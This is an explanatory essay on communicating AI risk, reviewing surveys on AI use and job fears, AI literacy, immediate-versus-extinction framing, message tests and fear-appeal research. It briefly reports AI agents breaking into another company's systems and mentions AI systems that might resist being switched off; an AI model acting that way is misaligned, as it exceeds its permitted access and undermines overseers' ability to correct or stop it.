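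This comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show that using AI made anyone more afraid. An accountant may use AI every day because it can do much of her work, which is also a good reason to think her job is at risk. A roofer has less use for AI and less reason to fear losing his job to it. The accountant's job would be more at risk than the roofer's even if neither of them used AI.

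The survey also compared the same workers at different times, which removes stable differences between people, such as personality. When workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, they were slightly less engaged, less satisfied and more burned out than when they had no such concern, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job. These comparisons don't measure how using AI affects workers' fear. It is also uncertain whether fear caused the differences, because news of layoffs could make the same worker both more afraid and less engaged.

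Management seems to affect how frequent users see their prospects. AI use was less strongly associated with fear among workers who felt respected or thought their employer cared about their wellbeing, and Makridis reports that this also held when he followed the same workers over time. In the article, the extra fear among frequent users is 11.1 percentage points lower when they think their employer cares, compared with up to 9 points lower in the working paper behind it, *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (2026). Good managers may reassure workers, but workers may also feel respected because their jobs are safer.

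Another survey found a similar link between using AI and fearing job loss. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked US workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 25% among people who used it at work and 18% among those who did not. Among users, every ten extra hours of use a week was associated with an answer about 3 percentage points higher, even when the researchers compared people of similar backgrounds in the same broad type of occupation.

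The more fearful half of users were also more likely to use AI for programming (17% against 13%) and less likely to use it for writing (34% against 49%). Hartley and colleagues suggest that people become afraid when they watch AI do the central part of their job, and feel helped when it drafts their emails. That is plausible, but the survey compared different people, so it cannot show that the tasks caused the fear. Some companies may push their staff to use AI because they plan to cut jobs, which would give those workers good reason to worry whatever they thought of the software.

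Hartley and colleagues found no clear sign that AI had increased layoffs or reduced job openings in the occupations most exposed to it. But their data on job openings ended in February 2025, and their data on people leaving work ended later that year. This evidence therefore can't show whether a worker in 2026 who expected to lose her job by 2028 was wrong or had noticed something before it appeared in the statistics.

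*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a survey of more than 1,500 American workers by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, seems to show the opposite. People who did not use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs in general, and 18 points more likely to call it a threat to their own career. EIG suggests that using AI may work like exposure therapy, because people see its limits. The gap could also be a selection effect, if people who think AI threatens their career refuse to use it.

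The surveys differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement. EIG counted personal use as well as use at work, and compared any use with none. Gallup compared frequent users with occasional ones, so people who never use AI and people who use it constantly may both be more worried than occasional users. EIG also asked whether AI was mainly a threat or an opportunity. A programmer could answer "opportunity" because she expects AI skills to help her find better work, and still tell Hartley and colleagues that she has a one-in-four chance of losing her present job.

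Using AI may also affect whether people apply a general worry to themselves. In *Substance or Spectacle*, Ford (2026) reanalyzed a Pew survey of American workers from December 2022. Workers who expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general were more likely to expect one on themselves, and this link was stronger among heavy users of AI. Heavy users were no more likely than others to expect a major impact on workers in general. Ford describes these answers as concern, but someone can expect a major impact and welcome it. The survey also took place when ChatGPT was only two weeks old, so heavy use of AI rarely meant using a chatbot.

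### Why use and concern can both grow

Outside the workplace, users are usually more favorable toward AI than non-users. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed a non-probability sample of 1,330 US adults in May 2024. People with more experience of tools like ChatGPT were slightly less concerned about eight possible outcomes of AI, from election fakes to robot caregivers, and much more supportive of developing AI further. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for education, gender and trust in science.

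Even if users are less concerned about AI than non-users, concern has not fallen as more people have started using it. In Slovenia, the Center for Social Informatics at the University of Ljubljana found that the share of internet users who use generative AI rose from 51% in 2025 to 80% in May 2026. Over the same period, concern about AI's future grew and trust in AI services fell among both new and existing users.

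The Slovenian survey also found that intensive users felt more positive about the future development of AI than users overall. Among all users, 42% were concerned and 15% were enthusiastic. Among intensive users, 19% were concerned and 38% were enthusiastic. Someone who interviewed only intensive users would badly misjudge how most users feel.

Opinion in Switzerland changed in a similar way around the launch of ChatGPT. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and about 1,500 others in summer 2023. Both groups rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decisions, including whether to give someone a loan, diagnose a patient or release a prisoner. On average across the seven, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted only humans to make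 these decisions rose from 18% to 26%.

By the summer of 2023, 45% of the Swiss respondents had tried ChatGPT. Each round of the survey had different respondents, so it cannot show whether the people who had tried ChatGPT were the ones who had turned against AI. The survey's introduction excluded fictional machines such as Skynet, the enemy in the *Terminator* films, so the change was probably not about robot uprisings. People do not normally use a chatbot for any of the seven decisions.

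A calculation shows why chatbot use and concern about AI can grow together. Suppose that 40% of chatbot users and 55% of non-users are concerned about AI (both figures are invented). In 2024, Pew found that 33% of adults used chatbots, which would put total concern at 0.33 × 40% + 0.67 × 55%, or about 50%. By 2026, use had grown to 49%. If both groups stayed as concerned, the total would fall to 0.49 × 40% + 0.51 × 55%, or about 48%. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited instead rose from 51% to 52%.

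The expected fall to 48% assumes that the 16 in every 100 adults who started using chatbots were as concerned as other non-users before they started, and then became as relaxed as existing users. Two other possibilities would leave the total unchanged.

| What happened to the new users | Users concerned | Non-users concerned | All adults concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they started (33% use chatbots) | 40% | 55% | 50% |
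| Using a chatbot made them less concerned (49% use chatbots) | 40% | 55% | 48% |
| They were already less concerned, and did not change (49%) | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| They were as concerned as other non-users, and did not change (49%) | 45% | 55% | 50% |

If the new users were already less concerned than other non-users, the remaining non-users look more worried than before because the less concerned people have left their group. If the new users were typical non-users who kept their views, users as a group look more worried. Nobody has changed their mind in either case, so a headline such as "chatbot users are losing their enthusiasm" can be true of users as a group even when no individual user has become less enthusiastic.

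The Danish survey suggests that selection matters, since most of the people who later tried ChatGPT were already favorable. If selection explains the whole gap in concern between American users and non-users, the change between 2024 and 2026 needs little explanation, because a one-point rise could be chance. If use did make new users less concerned, something else must have raised overall concern by about 3 points to offset that fall and produce the small rise. Both selection and use may contribute to the gap, in which case the increase from other causes would have been smaller.

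The Danes who had never used ChatGPT also became more negative, so something other than their own experience with it must have changed their views. News coverage is a plausible cause. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI roughly tripled during the boom. In the United States, concern rose sharply in 2023, when most people had not yet tried a chatbot.

Some of the change may come from use itself, as the surveys of workers suggest. People also judge their own experience with AI separately from its effects on others. Slovenian users reported on average that generative AI had improved their personal satisfaction and social life, while pessimism grew about its effects on employment and relationships. A student can be grateful for AI's help with her statistics homework and still expect it to take the job she is studying for. More good experiences with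 homework may not change that expectation.

### Knowing about AI is different from using it

How often someone uses a chatbot doesn't necessarily show how well they understand it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. It seems natural to expect the opposite. When they asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

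The researchers found the opposite in most of their studies. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating about 0.05 lower, so a student with 20 correct answers would be about half a point below one with 10. Many students failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

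Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who know less about AI are more impressed when it does something that seems to need a human quality, such as a sense of humor, and this makes them want to use it. People who know more can see how a system could recognize a funny joke without finding anything funny. In their last study, the result reversed for tasks that do not seem to need distinctly human qualities, with people who knew more about AI being more willing to rely on it.

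In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more interested in using it, but they also thought it less capable and were more afraid of its impact on humanity. So when a group is eagerly trying a chatbot, an explainer can't assume that they understand it or are unworried.

The studies measured what people already knew about AI without teaching them anything, so they cannot show that teaching people about AI would make them less keen to use it. Tully and colleagues warn companies that explaining AI may reduce its appeal, but someone who wants the public to have an accurate view need not mind if people stop seeing AI as magical.

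The kind of knowledge matters too. The students' test covered topics such as where companies use algorithms, how the algorithms work and which rules apply to them. People who did well on such tests were less afraid of AI. But among the AI experts in Field's survey, those least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were the least worried. Learning how a chatbot produces a sentence could reduce a person's worry, while learning why an AI system might resist being switched off could increase it.

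### What to expect from a first session

A first session will probably make people less nervous about the chatbot they use. Free exploration is enjoyable, but *Use matters* suggests it can leave people with inflated hopes. This is another reason to include questions whose answers people can check, though nobody seems to have compared the two approaches for this purpose.

A short warning at the start may also help. In the experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants had at least three exchanges with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a general warning, which helped protect them from being persuaded. Beginners will also eventually encounter a chatbot that sounds confident, and telling them this beforehand takes less than a minute.

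The session is most likely to change the minds of people who don't have an opinion yet. But even in the Danish survey, most people who had been unsure and then tried ChatGPT did not move to a positive view of AI in health care. People with firm opinions will probably keep them, and may find better examples to support them.

Half an hour with a chatbot gives people almost no evidence about extinction, government regulation or the companies that build AI, so we should not expect it to settle their views on these subjects. A large change in those views would be a reason to ask what the person thinks she has learned. If she says the chatbot was too friendly to be dangerous, the session has given her a new misperception.

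Using a chatbot could make people more or less afraid for their jobs. A translator who watches one translate a text in ten seconds may become more worried. Telling her that people usually feel better after trying AI would not help, and might not be true in her case. It would be more useful to let her test the chatbot on a difficult text from her own work and see how much of her job it can do.

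## Choosing which risks to talk about

Nobody can cover every AI risk in a 20-minute talk. Some speakers concentrate on immediate harms, some on existential risk, and some start with the first and move on to the second. The choice depends partly on which risks the speaker thinks are most serious. Experiments on messages can show how audiences react, but they can't settle which risks are most serious.

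### Immediate harms, existential risk or both in turn

People who want to focus on immediate harms point out that AI is already harming people. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in the essay *Big bang, low bar*, called existential warnings "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". Some campaigners also have a practical reason. The AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry AI activists rethink their strategy* includes a plea to present AI as an issue "affecting people's material lives" rather than as "this abstract tech thing over there". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* presents an objection based on justice, that wealthy people in the global North try to prevent future suffering while ignoring the suffering AI already causes elsewhere.

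The case for talking about existential risk rests on how much is at stake. *Big bang, low bar* answers the editorial by arguing that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Many people seem to agree. In the studies reported in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, 2,147 people in the United States and China thought that preventing human extinction deserved far more resources, though the median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at only 5%. Some campaigners also think that asking openly for what they want works. *One year of PauseAI UK* sets out a plan to organize large numbers of citizens to "boldly advocate for an AI pause".

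The third strategy, which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues recommend in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), is to start with harms that people already recognize, such as threats to jobs and children, and use the resulting pressure to get rules that also cover catastrophes. For example, anger about chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves could lead to compulsory safety tests and independent audits, which might also catch a model that could help someone build a weapon. A single message can follow the same order. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends one that goes from jobs and data centers to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then to catastrophe.

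Supporters of discussing immediate harms before extinction risk can point to a precedent in Britain. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes how the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which regulates far more than the kind of material she saw. But Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign about immediate harms may get no further than parental controls or content warnings, which would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

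Dividing AI risks into immediate harms and existential risk also leaves a lot out. When Saeri and colleagues asked their specialists to pick the three risks that concerned them most, no more than 27% picked any one risk. They picked weapons and cyberattacks most often, followed by the concentration of power. A few companies or governments could gain far too much power without killing anyone, and the process may already have started, so this risk doesn't fit neatly into either category. An explainer who leads with "the most serious risk" is making a judgment that many experts will dispute.

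Organizations can cooperate without agreeing on which risks to talk about first, though a single speaker still has to choose. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of labor and family groups as well as PauseAI, which campaigns mainly about extinction.

### Does talk of extinction distract from immediate harms?

Many critics believe that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on members of the public in three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

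The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the three reading groups.

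Participants then judged how likely AI was to cause various harms or be capable of causing them ("capability"), whether the harms would happen within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant they would be if they happened ("impact"). The table shows the difference in ratings between people who had read existential headlines and people who had read nothing.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
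|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
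| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, luck alone would make three or four of these appear true, so they adjusted the p-values upward.

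If existential headlines distracted people from immediate risks, the seven differences for those risks should be negative, but only one is. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value just above the significance threshold. The third study repeated the question with more people and found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is still plausible, but a much larger one is unlikely. In the first study, the existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms.

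Hoes and Gilardi write that people are "much more concerned" about immediate risks than existential ones, and the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* says "much more worried". None of the three questions was about worry. People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, which is odd because extinction would be worse than job losses.

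The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people dismiss immediate harms a few minutes later, but they don't show the effect of years of such headlines. The survey questions mentioned the immediate harms, so the answers don't show whether participants would have thought of them unprompted. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page.

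The distraction claim is often about institutions. A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that existential fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on extinction can't spend the same million on fighting deepfakes, even if its donors worry about both. Testing this version of the claim would mean following budgets and laws over several years.

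### Ranking messages against each other

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which risks would move people to act. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans from online panels which messages would make them most and least likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

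Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. The weapons messages did moderately well, mainly because of the oldest participants and Trump voters.

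The researchers used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and the weakest of four messages each time. The combination of messages changed between questions, and each person saw every message about three times. This method avoids a common problem with rating scales, where many people give everything a high score.

Suppose 100 people see the same four messages once. The simplest score for a message is the number of people who picked it as the strongest minus the number who picked it as the weakest. (When there are many combinations of messages, researchers usually also account for which messages each one was compared with.) The last two columns show how many people would sign a petition after reading only that message, in two imaginary towns where 20% would sign without reading anything. All the figures are invented.

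| Message | Strongest | Weakest | Score | Would sign, town A | Would sign, town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 | 30% | 20% |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 | 29% | 19% |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −15 | 28% | 18% |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −35 | 27% | 17% |

Every message works in town A, where the extinction message raises signing by 7 points, but none works in town B, where three do harm. Best-worst scaling would give the same scores in both towns, because it records only which message people prefer. The scores always add up to zero, since everyone who picks a strongest message also picks a weakest one. In town A the extinction message is nearly as good as the best one, though a campaigner who saw its score of −35 could easily think it puts people off.

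To measure each message's effect, researchers would have to show it to a separate group, include a group that reads nothing, and compare what people then believe or do. Trippenbach and colleagues did not do this, so their test can't show that any message changed people's minds or led them to act. They also relied on people's predictions of their own behavior. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme may therefore be quite poor at getting people to write to a politician.

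Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could change a theme's score considerably. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality did so badly that it pulled down the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. A better-written message about extinction might likewise have raised that theme's score. Trippenbach and colleagues, who wrote the messages, already expected the extinction ones to fail. They had argued that such messages don't work because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives.

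All four work for organizations that campaign or give advice on the issue. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They aim to mobilize people, which is not the same as giving them an accurate view.

Part of their argument is also out of date. They wrote in November 2025 that concern about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60% despite years of warnings. That was before the Hugging Face break-in, the industry's own warnings in September 2026 and an election in which AI was an issue. Some measures of concern have risen since, especially among liberals and Democrats, though others may not have moved much. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a September figure close to the old 60%, but the questions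 may not be comparable. Even so, the same test of extinction messages might turn out differently today. Trippenbach and colleagues thought these messages failed partly because nothing like a runaway AI had ever happened, and a speaker can now point to AI agents that broke into another company's systems.

Extinction also came last in a more recent randomized trial of 3,467 British adults. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research organization Social Change Lab ran the trial in March 2026 and measured willingness to act on different AI harms. Environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Since the top score is exactly 100, the index probably shows each harm relative to the strongest one, and 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. The environment was not among the six American themes, which may be part of why jobs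 came first there.

More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is encouraging for campaigners, but the overall figure doesn't show which harm persuaded them. Social Change Lab warned in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund application for funding for the message experiments, that messages that work in an experiment may not mobilize people outside it.

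The forum post also compares a London protest by PauseAI, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which drew more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is weak evidence that extinction is a bad theme, because signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest. *One year of PauseAI UK* also says that PauseAI organized the protest with Pull the Plug, a group focused on existing harms, and that the two groups turned out in equal numbers.

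### Effects on beliefs and on policy support

Other researchers have compared people who read a message with people who didn't, which best-worst scaling can't do. In a US experiment from May 2024, 829 adults read a mock news article about AI's benefits and 877 read one about its risks, while 1,330 read only a short definition of AI. Both articles were about 400 words long and covered subjects such as health care, public safety and education.

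The articles changed people's beliefs about AI more than their support for policy. On a scale from 1 to 7, the article about risks made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative, and the article about benefits made them 0.40 points more positive. People who read about risks thought federal regulation of AI was 0.21 points more important, and those who read about benefits did not think it any less important. The article about risks also had an effect that few explainers would want, which was to lower people's faith in science to solve problems by 0.22 points.

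Because each article covered several subjects, the experiment can't show which subject mattered. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so the groups may have differed a little in patience as well as in what they had read.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar gap between beliefs and policy support. They gave most of their 2,142 American participants a short text about either AI's energy use or its environmental benefits. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, but raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by only 5. The positive text improved people's view by 21 points and lowered support for stricter rules by 4,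 though the drop in support could be due to chance. Although the negative text was about energy, it also made people about 11 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity.

Support for rules may change less because it was already fairly high. Support also depends on things a text about AI doesn't mention, such as how much someone trusts the government to write the rules.

The largest of these experiments was about work. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised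 to promote AI. The balanced version combined the two. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points.

| Statement | Mentioned job losses when arguing about policy | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +12.1 | +6.7 | no clear change |
| Balanced | +5.5 | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.9 | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The first column shows which arguments came to mind, which is not quite the same as what people believed. The groups gave similar answers when asked how likely they were to lose their own job to AI or automation. The pessimistic statement seems to have made people think about jobs in general without making them more afraid for their own.

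Support for intervention rose from an already high level, as 64% of the control group wanted politicians to act. The effects on particular policies were mixed. Readers of the pessimistic statement clearly favored taxing robots more than readers of the optimistic one did, while the optimistic and balanced statements raised support for innovation tax credits by 3 to 4 percentage points. All three statements slightly increased support for redistribution, and perhaps for regulation and education. For those policies, reading about the subject at all seems to have mattered more than what the statement predicted.

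When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election in the meantime and Germany's government had collapsed, so people had a lot else to think about, as audiences normally do after hearing a message.

The working paper's title also claims that politicizing AI reduces "mobilization potential". The balanced and optimistic statements did reduce willingness to sign a petition, but the pessimistic one, which is closest to a warning, had no clear effect. This casts doubt on the American message test as proof that warnings about jobs lead to action, since a message can rank first and still leave people no more willing to sign than if they had read nothing. The two studies used different texts and asked different questions, though, and a message from a neighbor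 might do better than one from an invented politician.

Stated willingness is also a poor measure of action. Almost 43% of the participants said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% signed on the website. Signing required an extra click at the end of a long survey. The researchers could not connect the signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment can't show whether any statement led more people to sign.

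### Matching the theme to the goal

None of these experiments found one theme that is best for everything. It is more useful to decide first what the explanation is for.

| Goal | What to lead with | Evidence and its main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The risk that the audience misjudges most, followed by one of a different kind | The audience's own answers; the experiments measured opinions, not accuracy |
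| Concern about a particular risk | That risk | Hoes and Gilardi for existential risk; they measured how capable AI seemed, not worry |
| Support for a policy | The harm that the policy would prevent | Battiston and colleagues found that a warning raised demand for action in general, with mixed effects on particular policies; the effects had gone two months later |
| Action | A harm close to the audience's lives, such as local jobs, children's safety or a planned data center | The American message test and the British trial; neither shows which theme produces real signatures |

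If the goal is to help the audience understand AI risk, popularity is a bad reason to choose a theme. Teachers may already know more about chatbots and homework than the speaker does, and learn nothing from another warning. They might learn a lot from ten minutes on why an AI system can end up with a goal its developers did not intend.

Someone who wants to raise concern about extinction should talk about extinction. A talk about job losses is unlikely to do this, because it may only make people more worried about jobs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes 89 people who chose to attend an event at Harvard University. Before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73% to 85%. In an earlier survey, only about 40% of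 Harvard undergraduates had agreed. An event can strengthen the views of people who come to it, but these figures are weak evidence of how the other undergraduates would have reacted.

A speaker who wants support for a policy should name it and explain how it would reduce the harm. Someone who has just heard that AI will take jobs has a reason to want retraining or a tax on robots, but no obvious reason to want safety tests for new models. A speaker who wants people to act should also give them something they can do that day, because many people who intend to act never do.

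Opening with a harm that the speaker doesn't consider the most serious can backfire. The audience will reasonably assume that her first subject is her main worry. If she talks about children and chatbots for 20 minutes and then adds that AI might kill everyone, people may feel that she lured them in, and trust her less about the children too. They may also support the wrong remedy. Parents who win an age limit for chatbots may stop there, and a speaker who hoped for independent audits will have gained very little.

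Vivid stories can also mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", and acknowledge that such stories make people think the harm is more common than it may be. That could suit a campaign, but it leaves the audience with a misperception.

The same drawbacks apply in the reverse case. A speaker who thinks biased hiring software is the real problem, but opens with extinction because it draws a larger audience, also misleads her listeners about what she believes.

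A speaker can still reasonably start with a familiar harm if she is open about it. She can say, "I'll start with jobs because most of you asked about them, but the risk that worries me most is losing control of these systems, and I'll come to that." This takes a few seconds and lets people who are interested only in jobs leave after that part.

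## Raising a frightening subject without driving people away

Once a speaker has chosen a risk, she has to decide how frightening to make it sound. A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to change what people think or do. Health campaigns have long used them to get people to stop smoking, wear sunscreen or use condoms, but critics have long objected that frightened people stop listening.

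### Threat first, then efficacy

In her 1992 paper *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, the communication researcher Kim Witte tried to explain why some fear appeals fail. In her theory, the extended parallel process model, people make two judgments about a frightening message.

People who hear a warning first ask how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor or unlikely, they ignore the rest of the message. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988, US officials advised 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and the problem fairly easy to fix, but few people responded, because they thought radon was not very dangerous or that their own house had less than most.

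People who do feel threatened become afraid and then judge both response efficacy (whether the recommended action works) and self-efficacy (whether they can carry it out). If the message covers neither, they judge from past experience.

As long as people judge their efficacy to be greater than the threat, they try to control the danger, for example by buying sunscreen. Once the threat seems greater, they try to control their fear instead. They may deny the danger, avoid thinking about it, or decide that someone is trying to manipulate them. Witte calls the point where the threat overtakes efficacy the critical point. A scarier message makes people more likely to act before they reach that point and less likely to act after it.

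Suppose a retired librarian hears a speaker say only this: "In July 2026, AI agents that one company was testing broke into another company's systems, and neither company knew at first. Future agents will be more capable. If we lose control of them, they could kill everyone." The speaker has told her that she faces the most severe threat possible, but not what anyone can do about it. The last time she wrote to a politician, she got a form letter back. The model predicts that she will call it science fiction, change the subject, or suspect that the speaker wants a donation.

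In the second version, the speaker goes on: "Governments can make companies pass independent safety tests before they release a model. A committee here is considering such a rule and taking comments until Friday. Comments from residents changed its last two bills, and writing one takes ten minutes." The sentence about the last two bills supplies response efficacy, and the ten minutes supply self-efficacy. Now the model predicts that the librarian will write a comment. (The committee is invented. A speaker whose real committee has never changed a bill can't use that sentence.)

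Witte suggests that when people dread a hazard and find it unfamiliar, as with radioactive waste, they tend to see it as a serious threat that they can do little about. People also dread losing control of AI and find the prospect unfamiliar, so a speaker should expect most listeners to start out feeling powerless.

The model fits AI less well in two other ways. Witte counts angry protests by people living near a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, but protest may be one of the few ways ordinary people can reduce a danger they didn't create, and a campaigner against AI would certainly call it controlling the danger. The model also makes it easy to mistake disagreement for denial. An engineer who has studied the arguments for loss of control and found them weak will reject the warning just as firmly as someone who can't bear to think about it, and a speaker can only tell the two apart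 by asking for their reasons.

### What experiments on fear appeals have found

In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of more than 100 articles and found that stronger fear appeals were slightly more persuasive than weaker ones. A shortened French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), reports average correlations of 0.14 with attitudes, 0.11 with intentions and 0.15 with behavior. The correlation with defensive reactions such as denial and avoidance was higher, at 0.20. The same campaign can therefore persuade some people and put others off.

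*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest meta-analysis of frightening messages, covered 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, people who saw the more frightening message ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to what it recommended than people who saw a milder message or none. This means about 61% of them were closer to it than the average person in the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The average effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't.

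Both meta-analyses support the advice to include efficacy, but neither shows that fear without efficacy usually backfires. Allen and Witte found that when efficacy was low, a high threat was still more persuasive than a low one, which the model does not predict. They note that they may have had too few studies to detect the interaction it does predict. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired.

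Individual studies can differ widely from the average, though. In one small study on bulimia in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, the warning had a large negative effect without an efficacy message (−0.60) and a very large positive effect with one (1.40). In a study on exercise, the warning worked best without any efficacy message (1.42). Each of these figures comes from 40 people or fewer, so neither study is a good enough basis for deciding how to write a talk.

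Highly frightening messages were no more persuasive than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison. A speaker who has already explained that AI could kill people therefore has little reason to describe the deaths in detail.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analyzed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had more influence on intentions and behavior when they explained that the recommended action works. Telling people that they were able to do it made no measurable difference. Many appeals for political action stress how quick it is to sign a petition but don't explain whether petitions work.

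Some studies are less encouraging. In *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, an experiment with a disease-prevention course, adding coping advice to information about the threat did not significantly raise people's intentions to change, though the sample may have been too small to detect the effect. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behavior, and in it the fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

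None of this research shows whether fear makes people stop watching or listening. As Allen and Witte note, most experiments made people pay attention to the message, so nobody knows how many television viewers would have changed the channel. Someone posting a video online can't count on viewers staying to the end, as a speaker in a library probably can.

### From sunscreen to AI

A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it, whatever her neighbors do. Nobody can protect herself from the loss of human control over AI, because the outcome depends on companies and governments. An honest speaker can say that writing to a politician is easy, but she can't promise that it will work. It is therefore harder to convince people that the action will work (response efficacy) than that they can take it, and response efficacy was the part that seemed to matter in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis.

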